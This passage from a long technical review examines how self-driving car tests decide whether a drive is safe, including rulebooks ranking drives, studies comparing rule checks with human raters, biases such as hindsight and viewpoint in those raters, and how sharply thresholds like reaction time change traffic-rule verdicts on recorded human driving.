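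2. **Road compliance**, which concerns keeping to the structure of the road.
3. **Safety-enhancing rules**, which make traffic safer and smoother without marking an immediate danger.
4. **Social interpretability**, which means behaving predictably for other people.
5. **Precautionary measures**, which reduce risks that might arise later.

This rulebook matched the crowd's choice on 80.9% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for the earlier rulebook and its decision tree. The improvement is modest, since both results varied by two or three points depending on how the researchers divided the data. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to variation among raters, since the median rater also matched the crowd only about 84% of the time. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because always picking the majority's choice would score 100%, however much raters disagreed. In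 the earlier study, many errors were on pairs where an overwhelming majority of raters agreed.

The results also depend on how the researchers word a rule, even if its rank stays the same. The table shows three alternative wordings. The deciding rule is the one that determines which drive is better.

| Change in wording | Agreement with the crowd's choice | Pairs with a different verdict | Pairs with a different deciding rule |
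|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up all clearance violations instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Define "ahead", "left" and "right" by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre, not its whole body, to be on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The third change altered the verdict on about 4% of pairs of drives, though a legislator might consider both versions of the rule reasonable readings of "drive on the correct side".

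The second change is more awkward for supporters of rulebooks. It altered only 23 verdicts, but it changed which rule decided the comparison in 251 pairs, or 15% of the total. One of the main arguments for rulebooks is that a tester can explain a verdict by pointing to the rule that decided it, but in many of these pairs the explanation changed even though the verdict stayed the same.

### Priorities tuned to each scenario

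Chang and colleagues also let the order of the groups vary by scenario. They kept the safety-critical group at the top and used a program that swapped the other groups as long as this increased agreement with the raters. Agreement rose to 85.1% when the program could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when it could swap any two.

In one scenario, most raters wanted the car to hold its course near several pedestrians, but the default order of rules favoured a swerve or lane change. The tuned order matched the raters because it put predictable behaviour above the safety-enhancing group, which includes clearance.

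This correction may be the wrong one. If the raters objected because the pedestrians had walked up to the car, as the researchers suspect, the rulebook needs to distinguish between the car reducing the clearance and other people reducing it. Censi and colleagues had already made a similar distinction for collisions. Reordering the groups gives the same verdict in this scenario, but it does so regardless of who moved. In a similar scenario where a pedestrian was about to step into the car's path, the tuned order could favour holding course when the car should move away. The raters had also seen how each drive ended, while the car had to act before anyone knew what the pedestrians would do.

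The tuned figures are also probably too high, because the researchers scored each order on the same choices they had used to select it. The four movable groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and an average scenario has only about 18 pairs. Raising agreement from 81% to 86% takes about 84 more matches across the whole collection, or less than one per scenario. Selecting the best of 24 orders could produce some of that gain by luck. Because the pairs in a scenario share drives, one change in the order can correct several pairs at once, which makes a lucky gain more likely.

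A fairer test would choose the order using some of the pairs and score it on others. The researchers split the pairs this way when they tuned the rules' thresholds, and agreement rose only from 80.9% to 81.8%. The right priorities may plausibly still depend on the situation. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call may need to drive against traffic. But the experiment does not show how much agreement would improve on new drives, and a program would save much less work if raters had to set the order for each new scenario.

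All these agreement figures come from one set of choices. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who helped invent the rulebook, also co-wrote both studies. The researchers reported their rulebooks' failures in detail, but no independent researchers have yet repeated the test on new data.

### From better to safe

Even if a rulebook agreed with raters on every pair, it would not be a complete test oracle, because choosing the better of two drives does not establish whether either should pass. In the pair with two collisions, the rulebook is scored as correct for ranking the crash with the vehicle higher, although no tester would pass that drive. In other pairs, both drives might be safe and the raters might have preferred the smoother one. Helou and colleagues warn that their drives do not represent safe behaviour.

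The simplest pass criteria do not work well. If a drive had to break no rules to pass, about 96% of the drives in Helou and colleagues' collection would fail, including many that raters preferred. A test that checked only for collisions would be the same weak oracle that encoded rules were meant to replace.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) proposes failing a drive if the car could have done better. The paper's program first scores the drive against every rule. A drive that breaks none passes at once. Otherwise, the program looks for a higher-ranking trajectory that the car could physically have followed from the same starting point. If it finds one, the drive fails.

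This test would pass the Austin swerve if every alternative was worse, and fail a car that left its lane for no reason. It resembles the careful-driver standard, but compares the car's response with the best trajectory a computer can find instead of a human driver's response. However, the program is given every other road user's movements in advance, so the test can fail a car for not anticipating something that no driver could have predicted. The test can also be too lenient. If it begins when a crash is already unavoidable, the least bad crash passes, even if the car had approached much too fast.

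Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the failure rate could be undesirably high, because a drive fails even if the alternative is only slightly better, such as one that leaves the lane by a few centimetres less. They suggest adding a "Provisional Pass" that would lead to further investigation. The tester would then have to decide how much better an alternative must be before the original drive counts as a failure, because the ranking does not specify this.

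The original rulebook compares drives once everyone's movements are known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) instead estimates the risk of breaking each rule before the car acts, and gives each rule a threshold for acceptable risk. A trajectory is safe if no risk exceeds its rule's threshold. If no trajectory is safe, the ranking still identifies the least bad ones.

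In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions with them ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, with no ranking between them. Slowing down can make a collision more likely, because pedestrians may think the car is letting them cross. The example uses invented probabilities.

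| Response | Chance that someone steps out | If someone steps out | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | Hits them at 15 m/s | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | Hits them at about 13 m/s | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 2% | Stops in time | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep going, but move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | Passes safely | Lane keeping |

If a 0.1% chance of hitting someone is acceptable, the car should keep going, because that breaks no other rule. If it is not, the car should move over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a deviation of 1 metre, and brake hard otherwise. Slowing down gently can be best if the tester considers only the worst possible impact and sets the collision threshold between the two impact speeds. Each of the four responses can therefore be best under the same order of rules, so a regulator who published only the order would not have decided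 whether a car may drive past the pedestrians at full speed.

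## How often raters agree with rule checks and with one another

The rulebook studies measured agreement on which of two drives was better. Few researchers have compared a rule check's verdicts on single drives with people's verdicts. A 2024 study does this for one rule, and a 2025 study does it for many rules but with very simple driving software.

### A lane check and 50 raters

*How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, by Christian Birchler and colleagues, concerns a check that many simulator studies used at the time, in which a drive fails if the car leaves its lane and passes otherwise.

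The researchers recruited 50 people, 37 of them from computer science, to watch drives in two simulators, BeamNG.tech and CARLA. The raters watched some drives on an ordinary screen and others in a virtual-reality headset, with a view from outside the car or from the driver's seat. In each setting they saw a road without obstacles and one with them, and they rated the safety of each drive from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

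The raters generally agreed with the lane check. In a randomly chosen pair of one failed drive and one passed drive, the passed drive has the higher safety rating about 66% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This fits the earlier result of Jahangirova and colleagues, whose raters' scores depended most on the car's distance from the middle of its lane.

Obstacles affected ratings mainly when the car left its lane. When two drives that failed the lane check were compared, one with obstacles and one without, the one without was rated higher 71% of the time. For drives that passed, the figure was 56%, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The lane check doesn't take obstacles into account, but people consider leaving the lane much worse when there is something to hit. One rater scored a drive as "unsafe" but not "very unsafe" because "there was no threat by driving on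 the grass". Several others complained that the car had hit the obstacles, so a collision check would have caught part of what the lane check missed.

Birchler and colleagues begin with two drives that they consider unsafe even though both passed the lane check. In CARLA, the car stayed in its lane but appeared to go through a red light without stopping. The researchers could not tell whether the light was already red when the car drove past or changed just afterwards. In BeamNG.tech, the car also stayed in its lane, but it ignored a speed bump and approached a row of solid posts at 50 km/h.

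These examples are evidence against a single-rule test, which few supporters of encoded rules would defend. A red-light check, like the one Sun and colleagues wrote for Apollo, could settle the CARLA case from the recorded times. The lane check's misses are therefore weak evidence of how well a full set of traffic rules would match people's judgement.

In some of the CARLA drives, raters could control the car's speed with a keyboard while the software steered. They rated these drives as safer (p = 0.013, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 1.3% of the time if control had no effect). Being in control may have biased the raters, but a rater who slowed down before a hazard may also have made the drive safer, in which case the higher rating was correct. The raters had also already watched other drives in CARLA, so they may have got used to it.

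### Traffic rules as expected changes

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, covered far more rules by using metamorphic testing. The tester changes a scene and specifies how the car's behaviour should change in response, without defining the correct speed for the scene. For example, if the tester adds a red light to a junction, the car should go more slowly than it did without the light.

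The researchers used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into statements of this kind. Each statement specifies a type of road, something to add or alter, and how the car should respond. Three experts in metamorphic testing reviewed the statements, and over 93% of their ratings for each region were "agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers discuss two of the objections, both to statements that hold only in some circumstances. For instance, a car already travelling at 40 km/h has no reason to slow down when a 50 km/h sign is added. Another program therefore searches for scenes in which the statement makes sense.

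Image-editing software then added the red light, pedestrian or snow to real footage from Germany and California, and a video generator turned the result into a short clip. Six driving programs predicted a speed and steering angle for the original clip and for the edited one. If the statement required the car to slow down, the rule check reported a violation unless the predicted speed fell below a limit. The researchers set this limit from the spread of the six programs' predictions, not from any legal source.

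These programs were much simpler than Apollo or a Waymo car. Each was a neural network that converted camera images directly into a speed and a steering angle, and its predictions did not affect the next image. The results are therefore evidence about the rule check more than about self-driving cars.

Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers to find out whether the violations mattered to people. They told the drivers what had changed and asked whether the predicted motion was reasonable. The table compares the drivers' answers with the rule check.

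| | Raters consider the motion reasonable | Raters consider it unreasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule check reports a violation** | 14.8% (false alarms) | 29.3% | 44.1% |
| **Rule check passes the motion** | 36.9% | 19.0% (misses) | 55.9% |
| **Total** | 51.7% | 48.3% | 100% |

The rule check and the raters agreed in 66.2% of cases. The check flagged 44.1% of cases, raters considered 48.3% unreasonable, and 29.3% were both flagged and considered unreasonable. Raters therefore upheld about 66% of the flags. The check flagged about 61% of the cases that raters considered unreasonable and about 29% of those they accepted.

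Two judges who gave verdicts at these rates without looking at the clips would agree about 50% of the time (0.441 × 0.483 + 0.559 × 0.517). Kappa is therefore (0.662 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.32. That is well below the figure of about 0.58 for Helou and colleagues' rulebook, although that figure is for a different task, choosing the better of two drives.

None of the four shares in the table corresponds to a whole number of the 118 pairs, so they are probably based on individual drivers' answers, not majority verdicts. If so, some of the disagreement between raters and rule checks arises because the raters disagree with one another. When ten drivers accept a motion and five object, a rule check will disagree with some of them whatever its result.

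The share of flags that raters upheld, 66%, also depends on how common unsafe driving is among the clips. Raters objected to almost half of these clips, but unsafe driving is much rarer in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 100 drives in 10,000 are unsafe and that the check performs as it did here. It would flag 61 of the unsafe drives and about 2,800 of the safe ones, so raters would uphold only about 2% of its flags. The error rates would no doubt differ on a real road, but a check that flags 29% of acceptable drives would overwhelm anyone reviewing its flags.

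### The red light and the snow

Liang and colleagues describe one miss and one false alarm in detail. In the miss, they had added a red light. The driving program slowed down, so the check passed it, but raters expected the car to stop.

The original traffic rule supported the raters, because it told drivers to stop before entering the junction. The encoded version required only slowing down, because the language models translating the rule could choose only from slowing down, turning left, turning right and carrying on as before. Liang and colleagues attribute the case to the driving programs, which rarely predict a speed of zero because of gaps in their training data. That explains why the program did not stop, but the check passed it because the translation had dropped the law's requirement to stop.

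In the false alarm, the researchers had added snow and the program kept its speed. The check reported a violation, but raters thought the conditions were safe enough to continue at that speed. Liang and colleagues side with the check because they hold that a car should slow down in snow, and they attribute the raters' view to different driving habits.

That explanation is plausible, since people who drive in snow every winter may judge it differently from people who rarely see it. However, the researchers did not compare raters from snowy and mild regions, so this anecdote does not test whether driving culture affects ratings. The car's initial speed and the amount of snow on the road would also matter, and a rule to simply "slow down" accounts for neither.

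### Agreement among the raters

The 15 drivers did not agree closely with one another. Liang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.25 for the drivers' answers on a five-point scale, using a version of the statistic that handles many raters and gives partial credit for close answers. The 0.32 calculated above instead compares the raters with the rule check on a yes-or-no verdict. Because the two figures come from different scales, they do not show that people agree with the check more than they agree with one another.

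The clips may have caused some of the disagreement, since raters who cannot tell what is on the road can hardly judge the right speed. When the same drivers rated how realistic the edited clips were, about 65% of the clips scored above neutral, and agreement on this question was also low, at 0.27. In one clip, the software had removed some trees to make room for pedestrians. Another was blurred and unnaturally smooth.

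Birchler and colleagues' raters also differed widely. After the first BeamNG.tech drive, on an empty road, their ratings ranged from "very unsafe" to "very safe". One rater wrote that the car had been on track all the time, and another wrote that it "did not stay on track". The simulator may have produced slightly different drives for these two raters, but the road and driving software were the same.

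Agreement was higher in Helou and colleagues' study, where the median rater matched the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time. Those raters had passed a qualifying test and had only two options to choose from.

Measuring agreement also doesn't detect mistakes that all the raters make, because they still agree with one another. Psychologists have looked for such shared mistakes by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the ending of the story or the identity of the driver, and measuring whether the verdict changes.

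### Knowledge of the outcome

People tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *The Propensity Effect* (2006), Neal Roese and colleagues tested whether computer animations of traffic accidents, which lawyers had begun to use in court, make this bias worse.

*Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court* (Jarrett, 2006) describes an experiment in which people saw traffic scenes either as animations or as text with diagrams. Some saw a scene through to a serious crash. The researchers asked them to disregard the crash and estimate how likely it had been at the moment when the driver made an error, such as starting to overtake. These participants still gave higher estimates than those who had seen only the early part of the scene, and the gap was more than twice as large for the animations as for the text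 and diagrams.

Hiding the crash did not always help. Among people who saw the scene only up to the last moment before the impact, those who watched the animation gave the highest estimates, higher even than people who had seen the crash. This effect appeared only when the scene stopped close to the crash. Raters in simulator tests also watch animations, so a tester who wants to hide the outcome should stop the clip when the car has to make its decision. Stopping just before the impact could make the raters' judgement worse.

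Knowing the outcome also affects blame. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, in *The Blame Game*, gave 206 people in the UK short illustrated stories about six emergencies. In one, a child runs out from between parked cars, and the vehicle swerves left and misses the child. In one version nothing else happens, in another the vehicle hits a parked car, and in a third the vehicle hits a parked car and its passenger suffers minor injuries.

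The vehicle made the same decision each time, but people assigned more blame as the outcome got worse. Some of this may be reasonable, because hitting a parked car is evidence of poor steering, though the passenger's injury is much weaker evidence about the driving.

Severity may matter less when every case is a crash. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020), 396 people assigned blame for collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. For each type of vehicle, they assigned about as much blame after minor crashes as after severe ones, though they blamed the government more for the severe ones. Zhang and colleagues' stories included near misses, so part of their result may reflect the difference between a crash and no crash.

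Raters may also forgive a bad outcome more easily if the car behaved as expected. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes an experiment in which a self-driving car either stayed in its lane or swerved, when the chance of a collision was 50% or unknown. Participants knew whether the car had collided. A collision hardly changed their opinion of a car that had stayed in its lane, but they found a swerve much less acceptable if it ended in one.

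Everyone who has watched the footage of the car swerving around a fallen scooter rider in Austin knows that the swerve ended well. They might have condemned the same decision if the car had hit something in the next lane. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that swerving was the right decision than it would be if they had judged it before seeing the result.

Changing the wording of the question may reduce the problem. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of investigations into patient safety, people held healthcare staff more responsible when the outcome was worse, but did not consider the incident more avoidable. If the same is true of driving, testers should ask raters whether the car could have avoided the hazard rather than how much it was to blame.

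### Format and viewpoint

The way testers present a drive can also change the verdict. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 professional ethicists to judge stories about human drivers. In one story, a parent taking a child to school comes to a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The researchers also varied whether the trip ended in a minor collision and whether the driver was kind or cruel. About half of the ethicists read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos. The table gives the average ratings from both groups, from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

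| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Driver obeyed the traffic rule | 3.79 | 4.94 |
| Driver broke the traffic rule | 5.17 | 3.28 |
| No collision | 5.47 | 4.18 |
| Collision | 3.50 | 4.05 |

Ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, but those who read the stories preferred drivers who broke it. A collision lowered the ratings by about two points in the stories and made no significant difference in the videos.

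Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal. An earlier study with the same texts and similar participants did not find it, so it may not be a stable effect. In the team's second experiment, 146 students watched videos on a 360-degree screen. As expected, their personal ratings were lower on average when the driver broke the rule (5.00, versus 5.88 when the driver obeyed it) and when there was a collision (5.08, versus 5.81 without one).

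In both experiments, the driver's character had the largest effect on people who watched videos. This is unsurprising, since the videos opened with scenes, such as a parent abusing a child, that may have drawn attention away from the collision. A self-driving car has no such backstory, so the finding about character does not apply to it, but the effect of format could. A rater who reads a report of a swerve might disagree with one who watches the footage, even if they have the same values.

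The better format is harder to identify. Animation strengthened the effect of knowing the outcome in Roese and colleagues' experiment, while video nearly eliminated it among Cecchini and colleagues' ethicists. But the first experiment measured how likely a crash had seemed, and the second measured how acceptable the driver's conduct was. The type of screen may matter less than the choice between text and video. Birchler and colleagues' raters gave slightly lower safety ratings with a headset than without one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

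*The impact of visual perspective and anger on the actor-observer bias* (2007) describes an experiment in which people watched a simulated car swerve in front of a truck and nearly hit it. Half watched from the swerving driver's seat and half from a vehicle behind. Those who watched from behind considered the driver more reckless, but only if the incident had made them angry.

Viewpoint seems to matter less when the driver is a machine. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, people judged life-and-death dilemmas from the position of a pedestrian, a passenger or an observer. One dilemma set the lives of pedestrians against the life of the car's occupant. With a human driver, people who took the passenger's position became more willing to accept a swerve when three lives were at risk, and observers when four were. With a self-driving car, the number was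 two from every viewpoint. This is mildly reassuring for tests of self-driving cars, though such dilemmas have little in common with following a lane or braking for snow.

### Different standards for machines

Several experiments have tested whether people judge a machine more harshly than a human who drives the same way. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two, with 198 and 317 participants. Participants read stories in which a driver, either a person or a machine, made a mistake that caused a crash. Overall, they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes, but the difference was small and, in the second experiment, inconclusive for simple situations.

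The researchers considered whether people blame machines more because they expect machines to drive better than humans. Their results count against this explanation, since participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake. People may instead demand more of a machine before they let it drive them.

Participants made allowances for difficulty. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. A careful-driver standard would require such allowances, but a rule check with a single threshold cannot make them.

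Giving people more information about a crash can remove the difference in how much they blame self-driving cars and human drivers. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to act as investigators of a crash at a busy junction. After a short and deliberately vague description, average blame was 64.0 out of 100 for a self-driving car and 59.8 for a human taxi driver. The participants then learned five more facts, including whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and whether the driver had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9 and no longer differed significantly between the car and the human. Testers can therefore probably reduce this bias by giving raters a full record of the drive instead of a short summary.

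In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people blamed the machine more than the human only when there had been a crash. They blamed the human more in one of the six stories, in which passengers get off a stopped bus and cross in front of it. The researchers suggest that people expect machines to react quickly but expect humans to anticipate hazards, such as pedestrians near a stopped bus. If this conjecture is right, raters may be too lenient towards a self-driving car that fails to anticipate hazards. The main doubt about the Santa Monica drive was also about anticipation.

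Other results seem to point the opposite way. Awad and Levine (2020) reported their finding in their title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), people mainly blamed the human even when they accepted that the human had become less able to intervene. But in both studies a human and a machine shared the driving, so people could choose which to blame. When each drives alone, people usually judge the machine more harshly. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), for example, people generally considered the same action in an accident dilemma more permissible for a human driver than for a self-driving car.

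A crash can count against a self-driving car even when somebody else caused it. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, people who consider such a crash notice that the occupant was not in control and imagine what would have happened if the occupant had been. This may be related to Birchler and colleagues' finding that raters gave higher ratings when they could control the speed.

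A constant bias against machines would do limited harm in a test of machines alone, because it would act like a stricter pass mark. It becomes a problem when researchers use judgements of one kind of driver to assess the other. Sun, Xie and colleagues trained their scoring model on people's opinions of human driving. If people are more forgiving of humans, such a model could pass a self-driving car that the same people would fail.

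### One rater or a panel

A kappa of 0.25 is a good reason not to let one person decide whether a drive was safe, as Song and colleagues did when a single specialist labelled their test pairs. It is a much weaker argument against a panel, because differences between individuals partly cancel out in an average. A standard formula estimates how reliable the average is:

reliability of the average = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

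Here *n* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between any two raters' scores. If *r* is roughly 0.25 for Liang and colleagues' drivers, the average of 15 drivers has a reliability of 3.75 / 4.5, or about 0.83. Another 15 similar drivers would probably have given much the same averages. With five drivers, the reliability would be about 0.63.

The formula assumes that raters make their errors independently. Fifteen people who watched the same crash share a hindsight bias, and averaging their scores does not remove it. High agreement on a crash video is therefore weak evidence that the raters are right. Testers can measure the bias by giving the same manoeuvre different endings, as Zhang and colleagues did in their stories.

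An average can also hide a real difference of opinion. If ten drivers think a car may keep its speed in light snow and five think it must slow down, the average score will be somewhere in the middle, though few of them may hold a middling view. Kappa alone cannot distinguish such a division from careless raters, blurred clips or a vague question. One way to find out is to show raters the same clip again a week later. Those who contradict their earlier verdicts are unreliable, while those who repeat them and still disagree with one another have different standards. More raters or better video would help with unreliable verdicts but would not make people with different standards agree.

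## When a rule is broken and nobody is endangered

The four positions differ first on whether a violation indicates danger. Supporters of encoded rules usually treat it as a warning sign. The others think a car can break a rule without putting anybody at risk, and that a test oracle should be able to recognise this. Researchers can partly test this by applying the same rules to recordings of ordinary human drivers and counting how many pass. The counts show how often a rule check would flag everyday driving, but they are not false-alarm rates, because nobody rated these drives for safety.

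### How many human drivers obey the rules

Maierhofer and colleagues applied eight of their German motorway rules to more than 2,500 vehicles filmed by drones. Each recording lasted only several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left | 99.2% |
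| Do not hold up traffic | 99.8% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave room for emergency vehicles in congestion | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The three perfect scores mean little, because the situations they concern did not arise in the recordings. The low overall result comes mostly from many drivers who each broke a single rule, rather than from a few reckless ones. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most about 2% broke more than one. Hardly any of the drivers who followed too closely were also speeding. Some of the breaches may have been tiny, since the speed check has no tolerance and fails a truck driving at 81 km/h where its limit is 80.

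Far fewer road users broke the rules in data from other roads. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) checked four collections of recorded traffic that developers use to train driving software. The table gives the share of road users that exceeded each limit. Where a collection has a training portion, the figures come from that portion.

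| Check | Lyft | nuPlan | Argoverse 2 | DeepUrban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) | 4.48% | 1.32% | 6.32% | 3.01% |
| Acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² | 9.57% | 1.32% | 11.66% | 0.00% |
| Less than 2 seconds from a collision | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| Crossed a solid line | 0.16% | 0.88% | 0.78% | 0.04% |

These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all recorded road users, many of whom never had the chance to break the rule. A violation that is rare overall can still be common among the drivers the rule applies to. For example, German law requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in a town. At most 0.04% of road users in any collection overtook closer than that, yet in three of the four collections, at least a quarter of the sideways distances between vehicles and nearby cyclists were under 1.5 metres.

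A yes-or-no count also doesn't show how serious the violations were. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) scores drivers in six US cities from 0 to 1 on each of two rules. The distance score is the actual gap divided by the distance the car would cover in three seconds. The speed score is the speed limit divided by the car's speed. Both scores are capped at 1, which means full compliance.

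The average score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Over half of the drivers kept the full three-second distance, and almost 80% scored at least 0.75 for distance. Very few scored below 0.75 for speed, which means driving more than a third over the limit. Violations were therefore common but mostly mild. The distance result somewhat overstates compliance because a driver with nobody ahead scores 1. The speed result somewhat understates it because the researchers left out vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit.

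Violation rates also depend on whether a study counts vehicles or driving time. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) found that drivers on a German merging road were too close about 8% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 37% of vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' study, because a driver who is too close for one second in ten counts as a whole vehicle in the 37% but adds only a tenth of their driving time to the 8%.

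### How the threshold makes the verdict

Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), one 15 metres behind the other. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, Maierhofer and colleagues' safe-distance formula requires a gap of 11.1 metres, so the car behind passes. With the 1-second reaction time that Esterle and colleagues assumed in their own check, the formula would require 32.1 metres, and the same driving would fail.

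The formula gives the 54 metres of the German half-speedometer rule of thumb if the reaction time is about 1.7 seconds, but other assumptions give almost the same distance. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which encodes dangerous motorway situations from an international standard, uses a reaction time of only 0.6 seconds and assumes that the car behind speeds up during that time, then brakes at a comfortable 6 m/s². The researchers chose this braking rate to roughly match the rule of thumb.

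*No driver, No Regulation* (2022) describes a program for monitoring compliance with Chinese traffic law. It cites an even stricter requirement that vehicles travelling over 100 km/h on an expressway stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead.

| Standard | Required gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues' formula, 0.3-second reaction | 11.1 m |
| The same formula, 1-second reaction | 32.1 m |
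| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 53.4 m |
| German rule of thumb | 54 m |
| Three-second rule | 90 m |
| Chinese expressway law | 100 m |

The strictest standard requires nine times the distance of the most lenient. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that calculates safe distances, describes the library's values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

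In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch (2016) measured the effect of the threshold using recordings of 6,101 vehicles on US Highway 101 and 2,442 on a boulevard. They calculated the safe distance with a reaction time of 2 seconds, for a human who has to react and build up to full braking, and again with 0.3 seconds, which they chose from their experience with automated vehicles.

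| Reaction time | Gaps too short, Highway 101 | Gaps too short, boulevard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.3 seconds | 1.1% | 3.3% |

The vehicles moved in exactly the same way in both rows, but changing one number reduced the gaps counted as unsafe from most of them to almost none. (The percentages leave out gaps more than five times the safe distance.) Whether a rule check counts a gap as unsafe therefore depends on who or what is driving.

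With the same 0.3-second reaction time, 37% of the German vehicles failed, while only 1% of gaps on Highway 101 were too short. This is partly because Maierhofer and colleagues counted every vehicle that was too close at any moment. Differences in speed may also have contributed. Under their formula, a car travelling at 130 km/h must stay 52 metres behind a truck travelling at 80 km/h, far more than if both had the same speed. A driver who comes closer than that just before pulling out to overtake breaks the rule. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), by the German insurers' accident research body (UDV), reports that 68% of cars on three-lane stretches of German motorway were within 50 metres of the car ahead before they moved out to the left.

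A lenient threshold can also conflict with how the law treats human drivers. According to *Abstand*, by the accident insurer BGN, a driver going faster than 130 km/h who leaves less than three tenths of the rule-of-thumb distance faces a €240 fine, a one-month driving ban and two penalty points. At 140 km/h, that limit is 21 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues' formula, which is based on German law, requires only 15.3 metres, so a self-driving car 18 metres behind another would pass the check, while a human driver at the same distance could be banned from driving for a month.

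One way to avoid an arbitrary threshold is to base it on human behaviour. *No driver, No Regulation* does this to limit how long a car may straddle a lane line while changing lanes. Drivers in the paper's recordings took between 0.8 and 8.8 seconds, and it sets the limit at 6 seconds because 99.92% of lane changes were finished by then. This threshold will raise few false alarms, but it identifies unusual lane changes rather than dangerous ones. If most drivers had a dangerous habit, a threshold chosen this way would permit it.

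### Causes of false alarms

The simplest cause of a harmless violation is a threshold with too little tolerance. The Chinese monitoring program also checks whether drivers follow the best path through a junction, modeled as a circular arc. The researchers allowed no margin around this path, and many drivers broke the rule. Taking a turn slightly wide with nobody nearby would count as a violation. Adding a margin would remove most such cases.

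Other false alarms occur because a rule lacks an exception. The same program flagged a car for driving at 58 km/h in the innermost lane of an expressway, where the minimum speed was 110 km/h. The recordings include congested stretches, so the driver may have been unable to go faster. Trying to reach 110 km/h in a queue would have been far more dangerous than breaking the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues' rule against holding up traffic does not apply to a car behind a slow vehicle, which helps explain why 99.8% of vehicles obeyed it.

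The same problem arises with cut-ins. Maierhofer and colleagues allow three seconds after a cut-in, which matches BGN's guidance for human drivers. Esterle and colleagues' distance rule has no such allowance, so the driver behind is immediately at fault for a gap that someone else shortened. This would happen often, since Althoff and Lösch found that 14% of gaps on Highway 101 were too short just after a vehicle had merged, even assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

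The data can also be wrong. In the Lyft collection, Kurenkov and colleagues found vehicles recorded at almost 100 metres per second, or 360 km/h, and others that seemed to cross a solid line by more than three metres. They attribute the speeds to noise and the line crossings to errors in the vehicles' estimated size or direction. Noise may also explain why about a tenth of the road users in Lyft and Argoverse 2 exceeded the acceleration limit, while practically none did in DeepUrban, which drones recorded. Bogdoll and colleagues found vehicles that overlapped in the data, which gave the driver behind a distance score near zero. Researchers can remove some of these errors before a rule check. *SinD 2.0* (2026), which presents recordings from Chinese junctions, filtered out parked vehicles and other stationary objects so that the program would not mistake them for road users breaking a rule.

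Finally, a car may have a good reason to break a rule, as in the Austin swerve. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of safety principles from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, even requires a car to swerve out of its lane to avoid a sudden obstacle if this causes no other crash. In such a case, the threshold and the measurements can be accurate, and the car really has crossed the line. Kurenkov and colleagues' data may contain similar cases, since the median crossing of a solid line was 11 to 24 centimetres, about what a car might need to edge past a badly parked van. But the researchers did not record why drivers crossed.

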